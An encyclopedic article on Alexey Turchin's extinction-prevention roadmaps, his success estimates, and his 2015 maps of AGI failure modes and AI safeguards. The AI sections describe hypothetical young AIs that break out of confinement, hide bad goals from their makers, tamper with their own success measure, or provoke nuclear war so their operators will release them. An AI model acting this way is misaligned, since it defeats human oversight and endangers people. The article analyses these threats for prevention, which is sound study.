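# Alexey Turchin's Roadmaps for Preventing Human Extinction and AI Catastrophe

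## Where the roadmap came from and how to read it

Alexey Turchin is a Russian writer who writes about how humanity might die out. In 2015 and 2016 he posted a series of one-page charts, which he called maps or roadmaps, on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The main one, Turchin's *Roadmap* (2015), appeared on 1 June 2015 with the subtitle "Plan of Action to Prevent Human Extinction Risks". He tried to fit every known proposal for preventing human extinction onto that one page. He sorted the proposals into a Plan A and three fallbacks, B, C and D, and separately listed "bad plans" that he thought would make a catastrophe more likely. Companion maps cover the dangers themselves, how advanced AI could fail, and how people might make it safe.

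Extinction is the worst case of a wider category, existential risk (often "x-risk"). The review *Extinction of the human species* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. A collapse from which civilization never recovers would count, even if some people survived. Turchin is mainly concerned with extinction. When a commenter on the roadmap recommended Bostrom's categories, Turchin replied that he preferred the phrase "human extinction risks" because it was clearer. In the same thread, he wrote that preventing extinction means that at least several members of *Homo sapiens* are alive at any given time. He conceded that this definition could be better, and that it ought to cover posthumans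 who came from humans and still shared many of their properties.

Readers of the maps also need some AI vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or "strong AI" in some of Turchin's texts, is an AI with abilities across the range of human intellectual work. Such a system might undergo self-improvement, redesigning itself to become more capable, possibly many times over. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest "AI Nanny", a limited AI that watches over the world and prevents other dangers, including more powerful AIs. A singleton, in Bostrom's usage, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a world government or an AI. In a later version of the roadmap, Turchin's *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (2017),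 the box for the singleton mentions a super-AI that prevents every risk and gives humanity immortality and happiness.

### Two books and a list

Turchin's lists of dangers go back to his *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (2008), a Russian-language book on the risks of human extinction in the 21st century. (The book also contains Bostrom's *Parenthetical Word* (2008), a short piece whose title is probably an over-literal translation of the Russian for "introductory remarks".) While working on the book, Turchin showed it to a family friend, a geologist named Aranovich, and they discussed a hypothetical probe that would melt its way down to the Earth's core. Milan Ćirković had argued against any such probe because the molten channel behind it might let material from the core escape, change the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. Aranovich said that his own institute had designed a simpler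 and cheaper probe, and Turchin suggested not building it.

Turchin was less surprised by the new danger than by how easily he had come across it. If a friend outside the field knew of another way to destroy humanity without fully recognizing it as one, specialists in other sciences presumably knew of many more. Turchin, who says he likes to make exhaustive lists, began one of extinction risks and soon had around 100 entries, though he did not consider all of them really dangerous.

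His other subject is the death of individuals. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) introduces him as a "Russian transhumanist", someone who wants to use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging. He had already joined the two subjects in *Futurology. XXI Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe* (2012), a book he wrote with Mikhail Batin. The publisher's description presents the title as a choice that humanity might face within the century.

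Turchin posted the maps on LessWrong under the account turchin, whose latest post dates from January 2018, and afterwards wrote as avturchin. He paid the prizes for improvements to the main roadmap from his earnings selling art.

### The immortality roadmap of 2014

The scheme of lettered plans appeared in public before the extinction roadmap did, in a roadmap on how one person might avoid dying. Turchin made it with Batin and Maria Konovalenko, a campaigner for life extension, and they presented it in August 2014 at a conference on rejuvenation biotechnology organized by Aubrey de Grey. On 16 August Turchin and Konovalenko also took it to the White House and stood nearby with posters, one of which read "I demand funding for anti aging research". Konovalenko, writing for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), called the roadmap the political program of the Longevity Party.

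Plan A is to defeat aging, replace diseased organs with bioengineered ones and eventually scan the person into a computer. It includes individual steps, such as regular medical checkups, and collective ones, such as campaigning and paying for research. Plan B, for anyone who dies before aging is defeated, is cryonics, in which a company preserves the body at very low temperature in the hope that later technology can revive it. If cryonics fails, Plan C is digital immortality, in which future technology reconstructs the person from recorded information. Konovalenko acknowledged that nobody knows how much information would be enough, or how to tell whether the reconstruction would be the same person. Plan D, in her words, is "just hope or a bet" that a future AI will bring the dead back to life, or that some form of immortality already exists, such as "quantum immortality", the idea that in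 a large enough universe some version of every observer always survives.

The letters give the order in which a person would rely on the plans, but work on all of them has to go on at the same time. A person has to sign a cryonics contract before dying, and records of a life can be collected only if the person left some, so preparation for B and C must start while A still looks promising. Konovalenko wrote that all four plans demand action now. Turchin said this of only the first three in the version he posted on LessWrong in July 2015, which makes sense, since the fourth is a hope and there is little to prepare for it. He also described each plan as insurance against the failure of the one before, and noted that the plans could help each other. For example, digital records might fill gaps in the memory of a revived cryonics patient. His *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality* (2019)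 takes the same approach, with people preparing all the plans in advance and turning to the next if the previous one fails.

The extinction roadmap replaces the patient with humanity. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it, Plan C is to leave traces for whoever comes later, and Plan D is a collection of improbable ideas. Plans C and D are the most similar to their counterparts in the immortality roadmap. In both roadmaps, Plan C means storing information so that somebody else can rebuild what was lost, and Plan D includes quantum immortality. Turchin wrote only that the two have a similar structure. His copyright line on the extinction roadmap also begins in 2014, so he may have worked on both at the same time, but the immortality roadmap was public more than nine months earlier.

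The rule about preparing everything at once applies only partly to humanity. A patient can sign a cryonics contract without reducing the chances of a cure. Turchin thought most of the plans for humanity were also compatible in their early stages, but would start to exclude each other once the question arose of who controls the Earth: a stronger United Nations, one country, an alliance, an AI, or a loose network of citizens. He counted that question as a major global risk in itself.

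### Reading the extinction roadmap

In 2015, Turchin complained that nobody had put the existing proposals together. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and others had each argued for some way of reducing the risk, but their ideas were scattered across the literature and readers had no way to compare them. He wanted to collect them all, arrange them in a logical order and judge how feasible each one was. He told a commenter that the main point of the roadmap was to escape availability bias, the tendency to give most weight to whatever comes to mind first, by listing every known idea.

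Three years later, Turchin still saw this gap. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), he wrote that there were large lists of risks but only one comprehensive plan to prevent them, Musk's, which combined safe AI and neural implants with solar energy and electric cars. He also had a partial explanation. While compiling *The map of organizations, sites and people involved in x-risks prevention*, he observed that small organizations courted the large ones and tended to ignore each other.

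Turchin wanted the roadmap to be complete, so the inclusion of an idea does not mean he endorsed it. He described it as a map of all possible plans, from which somebody could choose a suitable group. For example, one box under Plan D contains the suggestion that if we live in a simulation, we might pray to its owners for help.

The plans are listed down the page, roughly from the most to the least likely to succeed, and time runs from left to right. In the row for Friendly AI, for example, study of the theory and fundraising come first and a superintelligent AI comes near the end. But Turchin explained to one commenter that he had left the boxes for improving humanity's resilience unconnected because they were themes with no fixed order. Red boxes beneath the first part of Plan A mark new risks that the plans themselves could create.

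Five steps divide the horizontal axis:

1. People come to understand the nature of the risks and develop a theory of them.
2. They prepare, by promoting the idea, raising money and building the necessary infrastructure. Turchin thought this could not succeed without step 1.
3. They take preventive measures with the technology of the day, such as bans and video surveillance. These are the more realistic measures, but their scope is limited. The 2017 version has the dates 2025–2050 here.
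4. They take measures that depend on future technology. These would finally close off most risks and might bring risks of their own. The dates are 2050–2100.
5. Civilization becomes, in Turchin's word, indestructible.

He thought that the steps fitted international control best, though every plan needed them, and he warned that the dates could move by decades.

The dates depend on Turchin's assumptions that exponential growth in technology is the main driving force of history and that strong AI would arrive around 2050, when step 3 ends and step 4 begins. Anyone who expects strong AI sooner has to move that boundary earlier, which leaves fewer years for bans and monitoring. Turchin's picture of the future resembles that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom he criticized for being too optimistic and leaving out global risks.

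Turchin named several alternatives to the model he chose. In the models of Vernor Vinge, Alexander Panov and others, technology grows hyperbolically, which is faster than exponentially, and reaches a "singularity" around 2030, when the growth curve goes to infinity. Standard economic and political forecasting is based on slow, linear change, and Turchin thought it quite good over five to ten years. In the Club of Rome's model, production and population fall sharply mid-century. Nassim Taleb and the novelist Stanisław Lem held that unpredictable events decide the future. Turchin called his own model relatively cautious compared with the hyperbolic ones, and added that it did not describe reality, since an unforeseen event or slower growth could upset it.

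### The map of extinction risks

On 23 June 2015, three weeks after the main roadmap, Turchin posted a map of the risks themselves, based on his list of about 100. He wanted something like the periodic table, where arranging the known entries well would help to predict unknown ones. One axis shows the basic mechanism of the risk, and the other shows the historical period in which it could happen. He also graded the risks as main, possible or hypothetical, and gave probabilities in columns for 2030 and 2050.

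One commenter objected that the map mixed up human extinction with the collapse of civilization. The commenter argued that running out of resources could cause a collapse but would hardly kill everyone, and that fascism, which was also on the map, sounds bad but isn't an existential risk. Turchin answered that the map was meant only for extinction risks, but that a collapse or a dangerous ideology makes extinction more likely. He conceded the point by promising to move such entries to a line at the bottom as "second level risks", which is a reasonable fix.

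Another commenter liked the map and asked how he had arrived at the probabilities. Turchin replied that probability means something different for an event that can happen only once and would leave no observers, so the numbers could show only the relative weight of the scenarios. He called the digits "more or less arbitrary", but said they had to show that the risks were high and growing and totaled around 50 percent, in line with estimates by earlier authors such as the astronomer Martin Rees.

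By that account, the figures might still be useful for ranking the dangers, but they cannot support the total, because Turchin started from the total and made the figures agree with it. The first commenter's objection also applies to the total itself, which was borrowed from Rees. His 2003 odds were about whether present civilization would survive the century, not whether the species would.

Turchin had offered prizes for new ways of preventing extinction, and said they had helped him improve the main roadmap. He offered none for this map because money might encourage people "to be too creative in thinking about new risks". He asked readers what was missing, but told them to send dangerous ideas to him privately, or to mention only that an idea existed if any description of it would raise the chance of extinction. His conversation with Aranovich had given him reason to think that such ideas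 were not hard to find.

### The related maps

Turchin kept adding to the series after 2015. Some of the later maps use different axes: *The map of global warming prevention*, for instance, has three variables, which are the level of technology, the urgency of prevention and the scale of the warming. The maps of 2015 appeared on LessWrong in this order:

- 1 June: the plan of action to prevent human extinction
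- 23 June: the typology of extinction risks
- between 23 June and 10 July: how to survive the end of the universe
- 10 July: ways in which AGI could fail
- 21 July: proposals for making AGI safe
- 28 July: the immortality roadmap, in a revised version
- 14 September: the Doomsday argument, which uses our place in the sequence of all human births to estimate how long humanity will last
- 2 October: digital immortality, on how to record enough about oneself for a future AI to work from
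- 11 October: the kinds of simulation we might be living in
- 17 October: currently available methods of life extension

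## The plans from A to D and the odds Turchin gave them

On 14 March 2016, Turchin published a written guide to the main roadmap for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It covers each plan, its weaknesses and his estimate of its chance of success. He wrote that there was no good plan, since each had risks and nobody knew how to carry any of them out. He still preferred a flawed plan to none, because other people could improve it and even carrying out a flawed plan might delay a catastrophe.

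Turchin evaluated around 100 ideas for the chart. Its 2017 edition, which has some of the plans under different numbers, gives examples for each.

### Plan A: preventing the catastrophe

In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin describes a typical man-made catastrophe as a dangerous technology in the hands of a dangerous actor, such as a terrorist with a virus or a programmer who overestimates their control over an AI. Progress makes the technology cheaper and available to more people, so prevention requires more and more monitoring, which has to cover the whole Earth because any country outside it could become a haven for dangerous work. This is why Plans A1.1, A1.2 and A2 all involve some form of worldwide control.

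Plan A1.1 is centralized control by an international body, something like a much stronger United Nations. In Turchin's chart, it moves through the five steps roughly like this:

1. Researchers model the risks, draw up a full list of them and develop a general theory of safety.
2. Supporters lobby, raise money, hold street actions and educate the public.
3. Governments create a "super-UN", with international law on existential risks, agencies for particular risks and inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They ban some technologies and freeze dangerous projects. One suggested method is "piles of bureaucracy".
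4. A worldwide authority runs a police force for existential risks and builds "active shields", which use advanced technology to control other technology. One of them is a "bioshield", a kind of immune system for the whole world.
5. The planet has united peacefully under a singleton, and the risk of a global catastrophe is close to zero.

Turchin thought this plan the most likely to succeed because it needs no fundamentally new technology or social arrangement. But people are bad at uniting, an attempt to unite them by force could start a world war, and any centralized system can fail. He later added that large institutions tend to predict poorly and therefore use more force than they would need if they saw dangers early.

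Plan A1.2 spreads the monitoring among everyone, an idea that came from readers' suggestions in the summer of 2015. One model is the writer David Brin's "transparent society", in which everybody can watch everybody else. The chart includes whistle-blowers, hacker groups such as Anonymous, prizes for anyone who identifies a risk, and local police and health authorities looking after their own areas. Turchin thought such a network would adapt to new risks faster than governments do, though he called the plan a little utopian. The plan is weak on enforcement. A commenter on Turchin's original post had already raised the case of a rogue state that builds a virus to blackmail other countries, and it's hard to see what a network of volunteers could do about that.

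Plan A2 is to create a Friendly AI. The early steps in Turchin's chart are to study the theory, raise money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on it, and slow down other AI projects. The AI later undergoes a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to superintelligence, then becomes the dominant force on Earth and eliminates suffering, involuntary death and existential risks. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* argues that controlling risks depends mainly on predicting them, and that a superintelligence would predict them best. Turchin acknowledged that "the best instrument of risk prevention is itself the main risk". The AI would also have to work the first time, because a hostile one would prevent anybody from building another.

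His 2016 guide lists two more weaknesses of Plan A2. The plan assumes that such an AI is possible, and even a perfect one could not prevent a nuclear war or an engineered virus that struck before it was built.

Plan A3 is to make civilization harder to destroy. The chart includes making critical systems safer, storing food and seeds, and eventually perhaps replacing people's biological parts or uploading their minds to computers. Turchin expected resilience to have only a marginal effect in most scenarios, mainly by helping the other plans.

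A reader who had co-written a book on food after a disaster suggested adding alternative foods to the guide because they cost much less than stockpiles. Turchin agreed and offered several ideas of his own, including planting potatoes across all of Russia, which he estimated would feed 30 billion people. The reader replied that if a nuclear winter cooled the climate by 10°C, potatoes might grow in the tropics but might not tolerate the stronger ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through.

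Plan A4 is space colonization. It starts with temporary refuges such as the International Space Station, continues with colonies on the Moon and Mars, and ends with nuclear-powered ships that carry generations of people to other stars. Colonists would be safe from an asteroid that hit the Earth, but not from guided missiles, a hostile AI that spread over communication links, or a biological weapon as slow as AIDS, which people could carry with them before anyone noticed. Turchin also thought colonization was impossible in the near future and dangerous in itself, because a large spaceship could have a catastrophic accident or someone could crash it into a target as a weapon.

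Turchin thought any of the plans could in principle prevent every kind of catastrophe, but that each suited some dangers better than others. In 2016 he matched international control with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and with asteroids, and Friendly AI with hostile AI. He was less settled about nanotechnology, which might produce tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. In 2015 he assigned it to Plan A1, but by 2018 he had assigned both it and advanced biotechnology to a beneficial superintelligence, because existing government systems were less likely to anticipate those risks.

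### Plan B: surviving in shelters

If prevention fails, Plan B is to keep enough people alive to start again. Turchin's chart includes underground bunkers, floating settlements, converted submarines, mines and remote islands. In October 2016 he drew a separate map of refuges, which is more useful than the main roadmap for judging Plan B because it shows which disasters a refuge could help with.

Turchin found few disasters in which specially built shelters would make a difference. They would matter if an asteroid between 1 and 20 km across hit the Earth. People would survive a smaller one in places that already exist, and no known shelter would help against a larger one. He found the same pattern in other disasters. An ordinary nuclear war, a natural pandemic or a supervolcano would be too small to require a shelter, while hostile AI, runaway global warming or self-copying nanorobots would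 be too much for any shelter. Shelters could help people survive several simultaneous pandemics, a war with far more nuclear weapons than in the Cold War, or a cobalt bomb, which would spread long-lasting radioactive contamination around the world.

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) examined well-stocked shelters with a permanent staff trained to rebuild civilization. Beckstead judged the expected cost per life saved unimpressive, but thought the cost per future generation allowed to exist could conceivably be impressive. The case for shelters therefore depends heavily on how much a person values future generations. Turchin agreed that refuges were of marginal use, though he thought they would help with more kinds of disaster. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018), which he wrote with B. P. Green, repeats the finding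 that most catastrophes are either too small or too large for refuges to make a difference.

Even within that range, a good shelter is hard to design. A large one could hold enough people and machinery to restart civilization, but it costs a lot, and an enemy would know where to aim. Desperate people outside might also force their way in and bring contamination with them. Small shelters are cheaper and easier to hide, and if there were many, some would probably survive, but each might hold too few people and supplies to rebuild anything. The ground gets about 25°C hotter with every kilometer of depth, so a very deep bunker needs a cooling system above ground. A shelter also has to release heat from its own power supply, and that heat could reveal its position.

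Shelters can even increase the risk. Somebody planning a doomsday attack might expect to survive it in one, and an enemy might start a nuclear war rather than wait for the other side to finish an invulnerable bunker.

Turchin's favorite design, the "Yellow submarine", avoids several of these problems. Governments would convert old nuclear submarines and put trained people of childbearing age on board with supplies and technical knowledge. Submarines are hard to find, the sea cools them, and some of their reactors run for 20 years without refueling. Food and repairs would be the main limits. He thought humanity should spend some money on refuges but not make them the center of its efforts.

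### Plans C and D

Plan C is for a world in which nobody survives. People would leave information, and perhaps biological material, for a later civilization on Earth or for visitors from elsewhere, who might use it to bring humans back. Turchin's chart includes "eternal disks", stores on the Moon, frozen brains and radio messages with human DNA. It also includes protecting mammals and other species, which would make intelligent life more likely to evolve again.

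A commenter on the original roadmap warned that contact with aliens could lead hostile ones to us. Turchin agreed that sending messages to the stars was dangerous, and said he had put it in Plan C because people should do it only if everything else had failed. That would leave very little time, since someone must still be alive to send the messages. He thought listening for alien signals was even more dangerous, because we might receive the description of an alien AI and build it.

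Plan D contains the improbable ideas. Some are requests for rescue by aliens, while others rely on unusual arguments about probability. For example, Bostrom's "UN++" method is meant to prevent disasters using the Doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random pick from all humans who will ever live and concludes that we are unlikely to be among the very first. Suppose humanity firmly decides to create an enormous number of additional people if some disaster begins. If the disaster then began, we would turn out to be among the very first humans, so the argument implies that the disaster is improbable. The method works only if the Doomsday argument is sound and humanity is certain to carry out its decision.

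Plan D also included "technological precognition". When a commenter asked whether this covered time travel, Turchin replied that time travel was too fantastic.

### The bad plans

Turchin's bad plans include:

- reducing the population, through extreme birth control or even a deliberate release of a biological weapon
- giving up dangerous science, or limiting human intelligence so that nobody can do it
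- stopping research on existential risks, on the theory that it only makes them worse
- controlling dangerous thoughts with brain implants
- thinking positively and starting to party now
- choosing how to die out, for instance by preferring a hostile AI to a pandemic because the AI might keep some memory of humanity.

Some of these bad plans resemble ideas in Plan A. Plan A1.1 includes bans on technology and the control of dangerous knowledge, but Turchin classed "relinquishment of dangerous science" as a bad plan. He also classed deliberately causing a small catastrophe as bad, though the chart elsewhere includes the idea that a smaller catastrophe could help unite humanity. Often the plans differ in degree, or in whether somebody causes the harm on purpose. Turchin recognized this overlap in at least one case. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* he described a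 totalitarian world government, which might come to power through a world war, as a variant of Plan A that may belong among the bad plans, and stressed that he was not advocating it.

### The success estimates

Turchin gave these figures in the 2016 guide:

| Plan | Success estimate |
|---|---|
| A1.1: centralized international control | 10% |
| A1.2: decentralized monitoring | 10% |
| A2: Friendly AI | 10% |
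| A3: resilience | 1% |
| A4: space colonization | 1% |
| B: shelters | 1% |
| C: traces for a later civilization | 0.001% |
| D: improbable ideas | 0.001% |

Each figure is Turchin's probability that carrying out the plan would prevent a global catastrophe, assuming that nobody carries out any of the other plans and that the catastrophe would be inevitable without any prevention plans.

Turchin's figures probably combine the chance that a plan is carried out with the chance that it then works. The meaning of "realization" isn't entirely clear, and the wording suggests that the figures assume the plan has already been carried out. But one of his reasons for giving A1.1 only 10% is that people find it hard to unite, which is an obstacle to carrying it out. "Prevent" also has to be read loosely, since Plan B takes effect during a catastrophe and Plan C after one.

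Turchin did not combine the estimates, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose first that the successes never overlap, so that in any possible future at most one plan would work. The total is then the sum of the figures, about 33%. If instead the plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.9³ × 0.99³) ≈ 0.29,

or about 29%, with C and D too small to matter. The total could also be much lower. If the plans all worked in the same futures and failed in the same futures, having eight of them would be no better than having one, and the total would be 10%.

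Turchin hoped for a much larger reduction in risk than these odds imply. He wrote that scientists put the risk of a global catastrophe in the 21st century at 50% without a plan, and that the most effective plan might reduce it by an order of magnitude, to about 5%. A total success rate of 29 to 33% would reduce a 50% risk only to 34 or 35%. To reach 5%, the plans together would have to prevent nine out of ten catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the plans were independent and the smaller ones kept their estimated odds, A1.1, A1.2 and A2 would each need a success rate of about 53%.

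The estimates seem very rough, since all of them are powers of ten and Turchin said that the notion of probability is complicated for risks of this kind. But even tripling the three largest to 30% each would leave a risk of about 17%, which is too high for a tenfold reduction.

The better defense is synergy between the plans, which the estimates leave out because each one assumes that nobody carries out the others. Turchin thought that international control could protect the world until a strong AI existed, that resilience would support every other plan, and that space colonies, shelters and time capsules could draw public attention to the risks. The benefit from international control might be substantial, since it addresses one of the main weaknesses he saw in Plan A2, that a war or a virus could come before the AI. But synergy would have to add about 60 percentage points, twice as much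 as all the plans contribute separately, and he gave no figures for it.

The 50% also fits Plan B badly. Rees's odds were for civilization getting through the century intact (also reported in Common Dreams' *Our Planet, Our Future*, 2021), and bunkers do little to help with that. If civilization collapsed and a few hundred people survived underground, Plan B would succeed by Turchin's standard even though the outcome would be a failure by Rees's.

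### Who would carry the plans out

The arithmetic also leaves out the harm the plans could do to each other once their backers compete for control of the Earth. Turchin thought the contenders, who might even include a single "genius hacker", could start a world war by fighting each other. The plans could therefore cause a catastrophe even if every contender wanted to make the world safe.

He thought that in practice Plans A1 and A2 would merge as governments relied more and more on computers and AI took over the functions of a world government. By 2018 he expected every variant of Plan A to lead to almost the same result, a global control system that combines surveillance with some form of AI. The system might be a single superintelligence, a limited AI at the center of a large array of sensors, or a network of many AIs. If he was right, the three estimates of 10% depend partly on the same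 thing, whether people can build a system that powerful and keep it from going wrong, so the combined chance of success is probably below 29%.

Nobody was in a position to choose among the plans. Turchin wrote that if resources were short it might make sense to concentrate on one, and then asked, "But who will choose?" He expected independent actors, each with their own idea of how to save the world, to cover the whole range. His example was Elon Musk, who was pursuing both safe AI and a Mars colony. Several plans would then start without a central decision, but the people behind them would be rivals who might later fight over control. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin conceded that his plan "has no agent". It describes what humanity as a whole could do, but humanity is not united, so individuals and states would have to find their own place in it.

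## The July 2015 maps of AI failures and AI safeguards

Plan A2, one row of the main roadmap, covers friendly AI, but Turchin made two more maps on the subject. *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels* appeared on 10 July 2015 and shows how an advanced AI could cause human extinction. On 21 July he posted a companion map of ways to make such an AI safe.

Turchin had presented the failure map in Russian at a LessWrong meetup in Moscow that June. He called the English version a draft because publishing his earlier maps had nearly doubled the information in them. Most of the entries came from a paper by Yudkowsky, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel's blog and a Russian blog called hitthelimit. Turchin added some of his own.

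### When an AI could fail

The failure map follows an AI through four stages:

1. Before it begins to improve itself. Turchin thought extinction at this stage unlikely, though he could imagine several ways it might happen.
2. During its takeoff, when it uses various means to break out of the confinement its makers keep it in.
3. After it has taken over the world and starts to carry out its goals, which may be plainly hostile or may be a flawed version of friendliness.
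4. Late in its development, when it may halt because of a technical or a "philosophical" problem.

There might be a chance to stop the AI between the first two stages. Turchin asked whether bad goals or self-improvement would come first and, following Goertzel, thought the goals would. For a short time, the AI would then have bad goals but be too weak to hide them. In the text that accompanies the safeguards map, he gave the example of an AI that raises its IQ from 50 to 90. It is still less intelligent than the average person, but people can already see it doing things it has no permission to do, such as improving itself. At that point they can turn it off. He compared it to a ballistic missile, which is easiest to hit just after launch.

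The problem Turchin saw with this is that many goals are harmless on a small scale and become dangerous only as the scale grows. In his example, 1,000 paperclips are good, a trillion are useless, and 10 to the power of 30 are an existential risk. The text for the safeguards map puts the dangerous number at only 10 to the power of 20, so he clearly didn't mean either figure as a calculation. A weak AI that makes paperclips has no bad goal to hide, so people could examine its goals closely and find nothing wrong.

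This objection applies only partly to the other warning sign, self-improvement without permission. That sign helps only if the makers have forbidden the AI to improve itself, because if they asked it to, they would have no violation to catch.

### Whether an AI might stop by itself

Turchin took the idea of late halting from hitthelimit. In his simplified version, an AI that keeps improving will eventually be able to solve any problem in a finite time, so it will finish whatever its goals require and then stop. One objection is that many goals have no end. Turchin replied that the AI might find a way to guarantee that such goals are met after it has stopped.

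He also imagined an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips and that comes to believe everything possible already exists. If so, the number of paperclips is infinite and nobody can change it, so the AI has nothing to do. He admitted that this was simplistic and that someone could disprove it.

Another of his arguments starts from David Hume's "is-ought problem", which is that facts alone never imply what anyone should do. Turchin had thought of this at 16 and found it deeply distressing. He thinks people act anyway because logic can't change their pain, instincts and emotions. An AI with access to its own source code would lack that protection. It might see that its goals were arbitrary and conclude that "the best optimization of a meaningless task is to stop its implementation". It might also simplify its goals until nothing was left of them.

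This argument doesn't work as it stands. If facts can't give an AI a reason to make paperclips, they can't give it a reason to stop either. To prefer stopping, it would have to value saving effort, and that value would be as arbitrary as the goal of making paperclips. The AI also doesn't need to justify a goal before acting on it. If it judged deleting its goal by how many paperclips would result, it would keep the goal.

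The argument has more force against an AI designed to revise its goals, because an AI that is still looking for the right goal could conclude that there isn't one. Turchin and David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters later reworked the failure map into a paper, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. The paper applies the argument to "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence.

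Even without philosophical reasoning, an AI could also stop doing anything useful by tampering with its own measure of success. Eurisko, an early self-improving program, had trouble with a rule that did this. Such an AI could still be harmful, since it might keep building memory to store an ever larger score.

Turchin compared the difficulty of predicting all this to the halting problem in computer science. His paper with Denkenberger goes further, claiming that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. But Alan Turing showed only that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will halt. People can still prove it for particular programs.

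The few comments on the failure map were mostly about this last stage. Readers suggested that a nearby supernova might destroy the AI's electronics, or that an alien AI might fire a very fast object at the solar system. One pointed out that a friendly AI could still cause a catastrophe by halting if it controlled all the robots. Turchin and Denkenberger write that after such a halt, infrastructure, brain implants and protection against other AIs might all stop working, while military drones carried on without supervision. But they think late halting is improbable. Ordinary bugs are a more plausible cause than a crisis of meaning, since an AI that rewrites its own code could add new bugs each time.

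### How later papers rearranged the failures

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), cites two of Turchin's texts from that year, one of them dated 10 July, as earlier reviews of how AGIs could misbehave at different stages. It also credits Turchin with describing particular failures, such as an AI that builds excessive infrastructure for a trivial goal or one whose internal modules conflict over different sub-goals.

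Yampolskiy distinguished four causes of dangerous AI (deliberate action, mistakes, the environment and the AI's own development), each of which could operate before or after deployment. He considered deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because whoever designs it can include every other type of failure.

Turchin and Denkenberger combined the two approaches. They classified failures by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the catastrophe. The second question is there to show where to aim prevention: at careless operators, at terrorists, at companies that put profit before safety, at the AI itself, or at a whole society caught in an arms race. They also included catastrophes that happen because nobody has built an AI capable of preventing them. The four stages of 2015 became three levels of power:

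| Level | Abilities | Example of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Possibly superhuman in one field, but unable to improve itself | A computer virus takes over many kinds of machines at once |
| Young AI | Slightly above human level, improving itself and fighting to survive | An AI starts a nuclear war so that its operators will release it |
| Mature AI | Rules the Earth and may spread through the galaxy | An AI turns everything into paperclips |

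The biggest change concerns the stage before AI begins to improve itself. Turchin had thought extinction unlikely at that point, but the paper has a long section on the dangers of narrow AI and warns that researchers neglect them. In one scenario, ransomware uses the money it extorts to pay people to install it on other computers and add new capabilities. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help much against such a program, which depends on the people who help it.

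The paper also describes a danger in the period of AI weakness that Goertzel hoped to exploit. A young AI might have to hide from its makers and stop rivals from appearing, without the time or intelligence to do this elegantly. It would probably choose something simple and brutal, such as provoking a nuclear war or making a fairly crude biological weapon. A stronger AI might be able to take over without killing anyone. An AI might therefore have the most reason to attack people during the period when it is easiest to stop.

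Turchin and Denkenberger also estimated how much of a lead the first AI would have. They assumed that about 100 teams would finish at even intervals over two years, so a new AI would appear about every seven days. They thought a week might be too short for the first one to gain a decisive advantage. In that case, several AIs would take off at once and might go to war.

### The map of safeguards

Turchin began the second map as an illustration of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy. Its three main categories are social constraints, such as bans and regulation; external constraints, which confine an AI from outside; and internal constraints, which are part of the AI's goals and design. Turchin added three more: using AI to create a safe AI, "multi-level solutions" that combine several methods, and a "meta-level" for general requirements that any theory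 of AI safety must meet.

He also divided the solutions into simple and complex. People already know how to carry out the simple ones, such as "do not create any AI", but most of them are weak. The complex ones need extensive research and new mathematical models. They could be much stronger, but they are less likely to be ready in time.

A later version of the map rates entries as "No", "May be" (about a 1% chance), "Marginal" or "Promising". For comparison, Turchin gave Friendly AI as a whole a 10% chance of success.

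He highlighted five ideas as his own additions. In the version that IEET published, he calls them "novel contributions", though he credits the second, catching an AI at the start of dangerous self-improvement, to Goertzel. Another is the "philosophical landmine", which uses the halting argument against a hostile AI. People would give the AI a task that hides an insoluble problem, such as proving its own existence, and hope that it halts or crashes.

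One commenter thought that landmines already work on people, and gave the example of Newton trying to understand the Trinity. The commenter suggested that mathematicians may have spent their whole lives on Goldbach's conjecture and remained obscure because of it. The commenter's remedy was to avoid spending all one's time on a problem that has long been unsolved, and to give it less effort as time passes. An AI could follow the same rule, and then a landmine would waste only some of its time. A landmine that did work might also disable an AI that was protecting people.

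Other comments were more practical. One reader wanted every box to link to a document that explained it. Turchin had already put some links into the file and asked for help adding more. Another reader tried to clarify the part about an AI Nanny, suggesting that other AGIs should have to give the Nanny access so it could verify that they remained peaceful.

### The promising entries

The later version has five blocks marked "Promising". Three match ideas Turchin had highlighted as his own: limits on self-improvement, an AI constitution and a multilevel design. The other two are value learning and AI built from human minds.

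Turchin's model for limiting self-improvement was a nuclear reactor, whose operators control the intensity of the chain reaction. But reactor operators can measure the reaction, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an AI. Stopping self-improvement might not be enough either. Turchin and Denkenberger report suggestions by Sotala and others that an AI could gain the power to take over the world without much self-improvement, for instance by designing weapons.

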